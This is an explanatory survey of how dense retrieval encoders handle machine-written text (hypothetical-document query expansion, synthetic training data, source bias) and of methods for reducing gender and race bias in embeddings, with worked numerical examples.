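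HyDE greatly improved Contriever, a small encoder that had not been trained on labelled searches. On a set of web queries, Contriever's ranking score rose from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100 when InstructGPT wrote the paragraphs, and to 48.9 and 53.8 when two smaller language models wrote them. For a version of Contriever trained on labelled searches, InstructGPT raised the score from 62.1 to 67.4, but the smaller models lowered it slightly, to 60.2 and 61.4. The smaller models may have made more factual errors, or they may just have written less relevant paragraphs. Gao and colleagues did not compare accurate paragraphs with inaccurate ones, so these results don't test the compression argument directly.

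### When the model doesn't know the answer

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, question whether the generated documents are hypothetical. A language model's training data probably includes Wikipedia, so the model may repeat the evidence the search is meant to find. They tested this on three fact-checking datasets: FEVER, which uses Wikipedia, SciFact (scientific abstracts) and AVeriTeC (web pages). Seven language models each wrote one document per claim, so the document and the claim had equal weight in the query vector.

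GPT-4o-mini then compared every generated sentence with the evidence that human annotators had chosen. A claim counted as matched if the evidence entailed at least one of the sentences. The results on FEVER, with GPT-4o-mini also writing the documents, were:

| Claims | Share of claims | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| All, without HyDE | 100% | 26.8 |
| All, with HyDE | 100% | 37.3 |
| Matched, with HyDE | 83.5% | 40.0 |
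| Unmatched, with HyDE | 16.5% | 23.4 |

Recall@5 is the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top five results. Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion helps consistently only when the model has already learned the evidence, which would make it much less useful for new or obscure claims.

However, the baseline of 26.8 covers all the claims, and the paper gives no separate baseline for the unmatched ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether HyDE helped on them. The unmatched claims may be harder, since an obscure claim is difficult both for a language model to write about and for an encoder to find evidence on. If Contriever scored 15 on them without HyDE, for example, HyDE improved the results by 8.4 points, but if it scored 26.8, HyDE worsened them by 3.4 points.

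The figures for the other language models suggest that difficulty explains at least part of the gap. On FEVER, the models that left fewer claims unmatched generally had lower recall on those claims. GPT-4o-mini left the fewest and scored 23.4, while Gemini 1.5 Flash left 29.8% unmatched and scored 30.1. This pattern would be expected if only the hardest claims remain when a model matches nearly all of them. Four of the seven models also beat the overall baseline on their unmatched claims, so HyDE may well have helped with those too. The paper's conclusion holds up better on SciFact, where only Gemini beat the baseline, and for Query2doc, a related method that adds the generated text to a word-matching search.

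An unmatched document may contradict the evidence or merely not contain it, so it isn't necessarily false. In response to a claim that deaths in the United States in 2020 were much the same as in the previous five years, the model wrote an article supporting the claim, although the evidence showed far more deaths. The article is clearly a hallucination, but it is still about American death statistics and could lead the search to the correct figures. Yoon's group labelled contradictions separately before combining the categories, so a natural next step would be to compare the two kinds of document and measure how much harm false details do, which the published results cannot show.

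Ambiguous queries cause a different problem. Gao and colleagues assume that each query has one meaning. If half the paragraphs generated for "Mercury" describe the planet and half the metal, their average embedding may not be close to good documents about either. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) identify unfamiliar and ambiguous queries as weaknesses of the approach.

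Some newer methods try to keep invented text out of the query vector. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) uses the language model to judge which documents are relevant instead of relying on hypothetical documents the model writes. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (2026) filters hallucinated terms out of the query expansion. Operators can adopt these methods without retraining the encoder, because the errors come from a separate model.

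### Machine-written training examples

Training data could have a more lasting effect, since it changes the encoder itself. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) reproduces the method behind e5-mistral, one of the encoders in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé audit. A language model brainstorms tasks for an encoder, then writes examples for each task, with an instruction, a query, a matching text and usually a hard non-match. The researchers generated about 500,000 examples with Llama 3.1 8B and another 500,000 with Llama 3.1 70B.

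Adding the smaller model's examples to ordinary training data raised the MTEB average of a Mistral-7B encoder from 63.1 to 65.0, and adding the larger model's examples raised it to 65.5. Most of the gains came from a few tasks. Examples that pair long texts with short ones improved classification by 6.65 points on average, but examples that pair short queries with long texts lowered sentence similarity scores by 1.34 points.

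The study did not check whether the examples were true, and MTEB would reveal little if they weren't. Contrastive training does not depend on whether a passage is true, so a false passage could in principle teach the encoder a false association. But one invented date among half a million examples probably has little effect unless other examples repeat it. A language model's writing style recurs throughout the data, so it is more likely than any particular falsehood to affect the encoder.

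### Which writing styles encoders prefer

Cao (2025), in *Writing Style Matters*, tested ten retrieval models for preferences of this kind. GPT-4o rewrote Wikipedia passages that answer real Google queries in nine styles, including clear and simple, formal and technical, and informal with emojis. Each model then ranked the original passage and its nine rewrites by their similarity to the query. Since all ten versions were meant to have the same content, a neutral model would give them about the same average rank. Cao's unfairness score multiplies the gap between the best and worst average ranks by the standard deviation of all ten. These are the results for five of the models:

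| Encoder | Type | Unfairness | Favoured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | LLM-based | 19.29 | Human original |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | LLM-based | 16.14 | Clear and simple rewrite |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | BERT type | 11.29 | Clear and simple rewrite |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | BERT type | 6.01 | Human original |
| LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b | LLM-based | 1.35 | Little preference |

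According to Cao, the two encoders that favoured the clear and simple rewrite were the only ones with machine-written text in their fine-tuning data. They favoured it whatever the style of the query, while most encoders favoured documents in the same style as the query, so that a query with emojis brought up the version with emojis.

Two encoders are weak evidence that synthetic data caused the preference, because they differ from the others in many ways. A better test would be to train the same base model with and without synthetic examples and repeat Cao's experiment on both resulting encoders. This would be fairly easy, because the synthetic data described above is public. The test would also need to distinguish a preference for simple language from a preference for machine-written text. SFR-Embedding-2_R did not favour machine-written text in general, since it ranked the human original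 second, ahead of GPT-4o's rewrite in its default style.

Cao's results are better evidence on whether encoders inherit this preference from their base models. SFR-Embedding-2_R and LLM2Vec-Mistral-7b both start from Mistral-7B, yet the LLM2Vec encoder had a much lower unfairness score. The strong preference must therefore depend on how the developers trained the encoder, not on the base model alone. Cao suggests that LLM2Vec's extra training in bidirectional attention, which lets each token draw on later ones, made it fairer. But gte-Qwen2 also uses bidirectional attention and had the highest unfairness score of all, so that alone can't be the reason.

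The encoders generally ranked informal and emotional versions lowest, which could disadvantage people who write that way. The low rankings may be partly due to length, since the energetic, friendly and expressive versions were longer than the originals, and Fayyaz's group found that encoders favour short documents.

### Do encoders favour machine-written documents?

Several studies have found that encoders rank machine-written documents above human ones with the same meaning. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this source bias in *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems*. Researchers usually test for it by having a language model rewrite human passages and then searching a collection that contains both versions. Because the rewrites are supposed to preserve the facts, the tests don't show that encoders prefer false text. But if machine-written pages on the web contain more errors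 than human ones, source bias would bring more of those errors into search results.

One proposed cause is that machine-written text is more predictable and so has lower perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, which the encoder ANCE scored higher. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on three datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that the training objectives for language modelling and retrieval overlap, so an encoder learns to treat predictability as a sign of relevance.

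A more careful estimate of perplexity's effect on the score used only the difference in perplexity between human and machine versions. The estimated effect was significantly negative in 10 of 18 combinations of encoder and dataset. The method assumes that machine authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also changes a text's length or vocabulary in ways that affect the score, the estimate wrongly attributes those effects to perplexity.

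Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, instead followed encoders through different kinds of training. Their score is the difference in ranking quality between human and machine passages, as a percentage of the average of the two. Positive scores mean the encoder favours human text. For Contriever, judged only by the top result, the scores were:

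| Training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled searches | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| MS MARCO, a large set of web searches | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| The dataset's human passages | −16.5 | 96.4 |
| Machine rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that training on machine-written text makes an encoder prefer such text, because they differ only in who wrote the training passages. On NQ320K, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages, that difference alone reversed a very strong preference for human writing. The effect is smaller over the top five results, where the NQ320K scores were 33.4 and −15.0. One of the other three encoders still favoured human passages after training on the NQ320K rewrites, though less than after training on the originals.

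The NQ320K result may also explain gte-Qwen2's preference for human originals in Cao's test, which used passages from the same source. If the encoder was trained on Natural Questions, it may have learned to give higher scores to that kind of Wikipedia text.

Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation by reattaching BERT's word-prediction layer to the trained encoders. The encoders gave the higher relevance score to the more predictable passage only about half the time, and 42.2% of the time in one case. This is evidence against perplexity as the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because the reattached layer was designed for the original BERT and may measure predictability poorly after the encoder's hidden states have changed.

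Training on MS MARCO can produce a preference for machine text even though people wrote the dataset. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The passages that annotators marked as relevant are more fluent than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. An encoder can therefore lower its training loss by favouring these features, which later leads it to favour machine text.

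Huang and colleagues tested 13 encoders on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on labelled searches favoured machine text on every dataset, while general-purpose encoders gave mixed results. They also trained three previously unsupervised encoders on MS MARCO, which moved the preference towards machine text in 34 of 42 comparisons. In the other eight, the encoder had already favoured machine text and did so less strongly afterwards. Perplexity, the study's measure of fluency, had only a tiny correlation with relevance scores, between −0.033 and −0.021. If the explanation is right, much of the preference must come from other features that the study did not identify.

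None of the encoders in these three studies appears to be LLM-based. Cao's small comparison is the best available evidence on LLM-based encoders, and it shows no common preference for machine text: gte-Qwen2 favoured the human originals, SFR-Embedding-2_R favoured one machine style, and LLM2Vec was close to neutral.

### Correcting the preference

Wang's group propose using a small sample to estimate how perplexity affects document scores, then removing that effect from each document's score at search time. The method leaves the encoder unchanged, but it depends on perplexity being the right thing to correct for.

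Huang and colleagues propose training encoders with non-matches drawn only from passages that are relevant to other queries. On a scale from −1 (all machine text) to 1 (all human text), an encoder trained this way had an average preference of −0.023, compared with −0.109 for one trained with non-matches mined from the whole collection. This may be because fluency no longer separates matches from non-matches when both come from the pool of relevant passages. But mined non-matches also make encoders better at retrieval, and the less biased encoder ranked relevant documents less well.

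Their other correction needs no retraining. They average the difference between the vectors of machine and human versions over 1,100 pairs of passages, which gives a direction n of length 1. They then remove that direction from every document vector v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

For example, if v is (3, 4) and n is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4). Across five datasets, the correction left between 10% and 67% of the original preference, depending on the encoder. It also worked in most cases on rewrites by a different language model. The method requires examples of both kinds of text, but the operator doesn't need to know who wrote each document in the collection.

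### Generated product descriptions and user profiles

Recommenders can also encode machine-written text. If a language model describes a tent as waterproof when it isn't, the encoder will correctly place the description near requests for waterproof tents, and the shop will recommend the wrong product. A false user profile could make all of that person's recommendations unsuitable.

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of either effect. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) come close in *EchoTrace*, which simulates recommenders that use language models to write profiles, add artificial records of users' choices or rank items. They report that hallucination introduced spurious signals and that exposure became more polarised over time. These findings cover several uses of language models, so they don't isolate the effect of encoding a false profile. By default, the simulation also assumes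 that users choose every recommended item, which probably exaggerates how quickly errors build up, though a separate setting mixes in users' real choices.

*HADSF* (2025) relates hallucination to accuracy in a system where language models extract opinions about product features from customer reviews. Mild hallucination often went with equally good or better predictions, and very low rates often went with worse ones. The paper suggests that some of what it counted as hallucination was useful paraphrase, and that models with very low rates stayed too close to the wording of the review. The models may also differ in ways other than how much they hallucinate, so the results don't show that false descriptions are harmless.

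A direct test would change one fact in a product description, encode both versions, and compare which users receive a recommendation for the product. Another test could change a user's supposed occupation while keeping the same purchase history. Running both tests with and without click records would show how much real behaviour offsets the effect of a false description on recommendations.

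## Reducing social bias in the vectors

Uriot tried to reduce bias by adding sentences to the text, and Kim and colleagues by biasing the encoder in the opposite direction. Most other methods are meant to remove information about social groups, either from the text, during training, or from the finished vectors. Operators can also choose a less biased encoder or correct the results at a later stage. Researchers have tested most of these methods on word embeddings, BERT-type models, or unconverted language models, so there is little direct evidence on LLM-based encoders.

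### Removing names and gendered words

Scrubbing means deleting names, pronouns and gendered words from a text before encoding it. It would have removed the differences in Wilson and Caliskan's main résumé audit, because the 80 versions of each résumé differed only in the name. But real résumés contain many other clues to gender.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how accurately gender can still be predicted after biographies are scrubbed. They used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 invented applicants whose short biographies come in an original and a scrubbed version. For each of nine encoders, they trained a small neural network to predict gender from the biography's vector and a few structured details, such as education and experience. The networks were right for 97% to 99.5% of applicants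 with the original biographies and 75% to 80% with the scrubbed ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. After scrubbing, gender was easiest to predict with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. OpenAI has not disclosed how it built its two encoders in the test, and none of the other seven is LLM-based.

Real résumés give similar results. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) matched 174,000 men's résumés from eight American IT firms with women's résumés that showed similar experience, education and skills. A classifier based on word counts predicted gender with an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting names and contact details lowered this to 0.78, and deleting words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Deleting hobbies as well made no difference. But BigBird, a BERT-type model for long documents, reached 0.82 on the same stripped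 text. Its most predictive words included "ballet" and "receptionist" for women and "forklift" and "scout" for men.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the words that most revealed gender. After 20,000 deletions, BigBird's AUC for gender was 0.64. However, they did not retrain it after each deletion, and a new classifier might have found other clues. A separate model, which predicted whether an applicant had received a callback, lost no accuracy until the AUC for gender fell to about 0.7. After that, its accuracy fell too. Some of that loss could be harmless, because if the recruiters favoured men, a model that can't detect gender will predict their decisions less accurately, even if it assesses the applicants better.

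### Adversarial training

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tested whether changing the training could replace scrubbing. FairCVdb gives each applicant two suitability scores, one unbiased and one with a gender bias. They trained a network to predict the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, and used the unbiased scores only to evaluate the resulting rankings.

Their adversarial network has a shared part, which processes the biography's vector and the structured details, and two output parts. One predicts the suitability score and the other predicts gender. The gender part learns to do this as well as it can, while the shared part learns to make it difficult. A gradient reversal layer between them creates this conflict. It passes values forward unchanged, but during training it flips the sign of the gradient, the signal that tells each weight which way to move, on its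 way back to the shared part. The loss is:

loss = score loss + λ × gender loss

Suppose that increasing one weight in the shared part would lower the score loss at a rate of 0.1 and the gender loss at a rate of 0.3, and that λ is 0.5. Ordinary training would increase the weight, because both losses would fall. The reversal instead subtracts λ times the gender rate from the score rate, giving 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so training decreases the weight. This makes predictions of the biased scores slightly less accurate but makes gender harder to predict.

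The table shows how many of the 100 best applicants, judged by the unbiased scores, also reached the model's top 100. Each figure is an average over the nine encoders. The published percentages imply that the 100 best applicants were 49 men and 51 women.

| Biographies | Training | Best men found | Best women found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 93% | 40% | 66 |
| Original | Adversarial | 91% | 61% | 76 |
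| Scrubbed | Standard | 82% | 66% | 74 |
| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 88% | 69% | 78 |

With the original biographies, adversarial training found more of the best women for every encoder, but scrubbing alone treated men and women more equally. Combining the two narrowed the gap between men and women for five encoders and widened it for four, mainly because the model found more of the best men. Each woman accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between encoders may be chance. All three alternatives found more of the best applicants than standard training on the original text, so hiding gender did not reduce accuracy here.

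In this experiment, the bias came from the scores in the training data, and the encoders only made it possible to tell who was a woman. This adversarial training leaves the encoder unchanged. An employer could therefore use it with an LLM-based encoder, but it does not reduce bias in a search engine that ranks documents directly by cosine similarity.

### Equal distances for the same content

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, retrained the encoder itself. They did not try to remove gender from the vectors. Instead, they required the male and female versions of a text to be equally far from a neutral version:

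|f(male) − f(neutral)| = |f(female) − f(neutral)|

Here f is the encoder and the bars stand for the length of the difference. The vector of a text about a father can still show that he is a man, provided that the vectors of the father and mother versions are equally far from the vector of the version about a parent.

ChatGPT and Gemini each produced about 43,000 sets of three versions from news sentences. The training loss has one term that penalises unequal distances and another that penalises any change in the neutral text's vector. An automatic check found the right gendered words in 82% of ChatGPT's sets and 83% of Gemini's. Some rewrites changed more than gender. For example, one replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Rachel", so the training treated sentences about two different people as having the same content.

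The second term in the loss limits the damage to the model. On the gender questions in StereoSet, the original BERT-large ranked the stereotypical completion higher 60% of the time, where 50% is ideal, and ranked a meaningful completion above an unrelated one 86% of the time. Training with only the first term lowered these figures to 51% and 64%, which removed nearly all the measured bias but badly damaged the model. With both terms weighted equally, the figures were 55% and 83%.

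A retrieval test compared how often the male and female versions of documents ranked higher. The average distance from an even split fell from 0.16 to 0.11 for BERT-large and from 0.16 to 0.10 for RoBERTa-base, the only two models tested. The test has 118 queries in seven categories, so one changed result can move a category's score by about 0.06. BERT-large's average on four general language tests rose from 72.0 to 76.6 because of a gain on one test, while the average of the other three did not change.

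The male and female versions of a text can be equally far from the neutral version and still rank differently in a search. Suppose the neutral text has the vector (0.5, 0.5), the male version (0.6, 0.5) and the female version (0.4, 0.5). Both are 0.1 away from the neutral text, as the definition requires. But for a query with the vector (1, 0), the male version has a cosine similarity of 0.77 and the female version 0.62. For a search engine to rank them equally, the two versions would also have to be equally close to the query.

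### Removing a direction from finished vectors

Projection corrects vectors after encoding, so the operator doesn't need to retrain the encoder or re-encode the documents. It uses the same formula as Huang and colleagues' correction for machine-written text, but removes a direction g that represents gender.

Suppose g is (0.6, 0.8), and two CVs that differ only in gender have the vectors (7, 1) for the man and (1, −7) for the woman. The dot product of the man's vector with g is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Subtracting 5g, which is (3, 4), leaves (4, −3). The dot product of the woman's vector with g is −5, so subtracting −5g adds (3, 4) and also leaves (4, −3). If a query for an engineer has the vector (2, 1), the man's CV scores 0.95 and the woman's −0.32 before the correction. Afterward, both CVs have the same score.

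Bolukbasi and colleagues, who applied this method to word embeddings, did not correct words such as "mother" and "queen", whose meaning includes gender. A fixed vocabulary makes it possible to list such exceptions, but an encoder has to handle any text, so its operator must either correct every vector or find a way to recognise the texts in which gender matters.

Several directions may each carry some information about gender. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this on what is left until gender is hard to predict. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the single direction between the two groups' average vectors protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other similarities less. However,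 INLP had better WEAT scores.

*LEACE* (2023) turns this idea into an exact formula. A linear classifier calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If men's and women's vectors have the same average, then every such sum also has the same average for both groups, and by the usual training losses no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

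x′ = x − W⁻¹u (u · W(x − μ))

In this formula, μ is the average of all the vectors, and W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. The unit vector u gives the direction between the two group averages after rescaling. The formula removes that direction and then reverses the rescaling.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to ten text encoders, none of them large LLM-based ones, to remove a document's language or source rather than a social group. When they matched German and Italian summaries of the same Swiss court cases, E5-large ranked the right summary first 17.5% of the time before the correction and 82.6% afterwards. Correcting for a document's source did not worsen results on retrieval tasks from MTEB, which they tested with two encoders. Removing an irrelevant attribute can therefore make search much better,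 but the large gains came from comparing whole documents, and Fan and colleagues note that earlier work with short queries had mixed results.

Nobody appears to have published a test of LEACE against social bias in an LLM-based encoder. These encoders' longer vectors would make LEACE harder to fit, because its rescaling depends on how each pair of dimensions varies together. A vector of 768 numbers requires estimating about 295,000 values, and one of 4,096 requires 8.4 million. With too few labelled texts, the correction could hide gender in the vectors of those texts but leave it detectable in new ones.

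### Bias that survives projection

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue that removing a gender direction mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean, corrected the vectors with Bolukbasi's method, and clustered the words into two groups. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. In another test, a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

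The correction breaks the link between "nurse" and "she", but hardly affects the link between "nurse" and "receptionist". A hiring model that learned from biased decisions could still mark down applicants whose résumés contain words from the same cluster. Parasurama and Sedoc's results support this concern. Classifiers predicted gender from scrubbed résumés with an AUC of 0.68 using ordinary word vectors and 0.67 using Bolukbasi's corrected vectors.

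However, some of the clustering is legitimate. The words with the strongest female lean included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those with the strongest male lean included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about sport are related in meaning regardless of any association with men, and vectors that scattered them would work poorly for search. Gonen and Goldberg's tests therefore show that a lot of gender information remains, but not how much of it could be removed without making an encoder less useful.

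INLP and LEACE partly address the objection, since they are designed to block linear classifiers in general, not just remove one chosen direction. But Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear, and later researchers have tried to block nonlinear classifiers too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) almost completely removes gender from GloVe vectors, and its method works better when it keeps fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees.

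Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested how much information about gender and race the earlier methods leave in BERT's vectors. Even after the best of them, a classifier could identify a person's gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to transform the vectors and minimise a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the group. This measure is 0 only if the two are independent, in which case even a nonlinear classifier could do no better than chance.

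Obliviator brought classifiers close to chance on BERT, GPT-2 and two decoder-only chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B. With DeepSeek, it removed gender from the vectors of real biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting people's occupations, provided it had the occupation labels during training. The loss was larger with BERT. This is encouraging for LLM-based encoders, which start from similar language models. But Akbari and colleagues averaged the hidden states of models that had not been converted into encoders, and tested the resulting vectors with classifiers. Vectors that still separate 28 occupations could have lost much of the detail a search engine needs.

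### When occupation and gender go together

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If men and women tend to have different occupations, vectors cannot simultaneously have the same average for both sexes overall, the same average for both sexes within each occupation, and different averages for different occupations.

Suppose a company has equal numbers of nurses and engineers, and women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers. One number in each person's vector is 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers. It averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it partly predicts gender. Subtracting 0.6 from every woman's number makes both averages 0.2. But female nurses now have 0.4 while male nurses still have 1, so a search that favours high numbers would list the male nurses first, a bias that the original numbers did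 not produce. A version of LEACE for use when everyone's gender is known would make the same correction, except that it would also add a constant to all the numbers.

He and colleagues propose equalising the averages for men and women within each class and leaving the differences between classes alone. In the example, this would change nothing, because male and female nurses already have the same number. They tested the method on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, not on text. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. The method would suit a hiring tool with a fixed list of occupations better than a general search engine, which has no fixed set of classes.

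### Kernel projection in a recommender built on Llama

Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, tested projection on a recommender made from Llama 3.2 1B. The recommender receives a list of numbered films that a user has watched and generates the number of the next one, so it is not a text encoder. Any information about gender comes from users' viewing habits rather than from words about them.

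The method first adds 4,096 extra features to the model's vector. Each is the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the vector's numbers, so that a linear classifier can detect some nonlinear patterns in the original. INLP then finds a projection for the longer vector, and the method keeps only the part of the projection that acts on the original numbers. When removing several attributes, the method uses a gate that sets how strongly to apply each projection, and small LoRA adapters meant to restore information useful for recommendations.

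Cui and colleagues measured leakage as the distance between a classifier's AUC and 0.5, averaged over the attributes. Without debiasing, the recommender ranked the right film first among 100 candidates 58.0% of the time. Removing gender alone cut its leakage from 0.219 to 0.009, but also cut the share of right answers to 39.7%. Removing gender, age and occupation with the adapters cut average leakage from 0.178 to 0.002, with 56.1% right answers. The paper presents both results as gains in accuracy because it compares them mainly with a rival debiasing method. Compared with no debiasing, which is the fairer baseline, accuracy fell by 18.3 points when gender alone was removed and by 1.9 points with the adapters.

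The method keeps only one part of the projection, which weakens the case that it removes nonlinear information. Suppose the vector has one original number and one added feature, and INLP removes the direction (0.6, 0.8). The part that acts on the original number multiplies it by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. The number shrinks, but a classifier could use it as well as before. The low leakage may therefore come partly from the training of the adapters. Even a complete projection would protect only against classifiers that are linear in the added features, as Akbari and colleagues point out about kernel methods in general.

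### Choosing an encoder and correcting later stages

In the thesis proposal *Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems*, Dutta (2026) plans to compare three ways of retraining encoders used to search crime reports. The first adds copies of each report with the suspect's race changed. The second applies adversarial training to the encoder itself. The third requires the average similarity between reports and queries to be the same for every race. The proposal has no results on these methods yet.

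The proposal also includes a simpler alternative, choosing a less biased encoder. In Dutta's preliminary results, ada-002 had the smallest average cosine gap between races of the six encoders, 78% smaller than the largest. But ada-002 also changed the rankings most, so text-embedding-3-small looks like a better choice. It changed the rankings least, and its gap was still about two-thirds smaller than the largest. Dutta would count a debiasing method as successful if it reduced bias by more than 20% while keeping retrieval accurate, so a successful method could still reduce bias less than switching encoders would.

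Choosing an encoder is also the remedy with the most evidence from LLM-based encoders. In the audit by Jouanneau and colleagues, neither Qwen3 Embedding nor PPLX Embed was fairer in every language, so an employer would need to test encoders in the languages its applicants use.

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) report in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* that a Backpack language model can reduce gender bias in ranking with minimal loss of performance. A Backpack model builds its output from a weighted sum of fixed word senses, so a developer can in principle reduce the weight of the senses that carry gender. Existing Llama and Qwen models have a different architecture, so this method doesn't help someone who wants to convert one of them into a text encoder.

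Dutta also plans to measure how much bias each stage of a search system adds. The encoder would pick 100 reports, a reranker would reorder them, and a language model would summarise the top ten. Dutta expects bias to grow from stage to stage, in which case correcting the encoder would solve only part of the problem.

A reranker could also make some of the encoder's bias harmless. Suppose that stating a suspect's race moves a report from 8th place to 15th. A search that returns only the encoder's top ten results would omit the report, but a reranker that rescores the top 100 could move it back into the top ten. The reranker could not correct a drop from 95th place to 102nd, because it would never receive the report.

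### Searches in which gender matters

For some searches, information about a group is part of what the user wants. Chen and colleagues give pregnancy and ovarian cancer as examples of topics on which documents about women should rank higher. Projection would remove this information just as it does in hiring. If the vectors (7, 1) and (1, −7) belonged to pages about heart attacks in men and in women, the correction would make the vectors identical, and a search for women's symptoms could not rank the women's page higher. Scrubbing the pages would do similar damage. Deng's method is safer here because it allows the two versions to keep different vectors.

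Removing gender could also harm searches unrelated to gender, because some of the attention heads that carry gender also match words between query and document. Chen and colleagues found this overlap in small encoders. They tried to control gender by adding a multiple of the average difference between male and female documents to the model's internal values. Adding it in the late attention heads moved the scores towards male or female documents as intended, but they warn that this could also affect word matching. Adding it at the input embeddings shrank the score differences whichever way they steered, possibly just because it added noise.

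An operator could correct the vectors for some queries and not for others. With projection along a single direction, this doesn't require a second copy of the collection, because the dot product of two corrected vectors follows from the original ones:

a′ · b′ = a · b − (a · g)(b · g)

A company that searches only CVs could apply the correction every time, and a medical library could leave it off. A general search engine would need a rule for when to apply it to a query. Checking for gendered words would not be enough, since "ovarian cancer" contains none even though sex is relevant to it.
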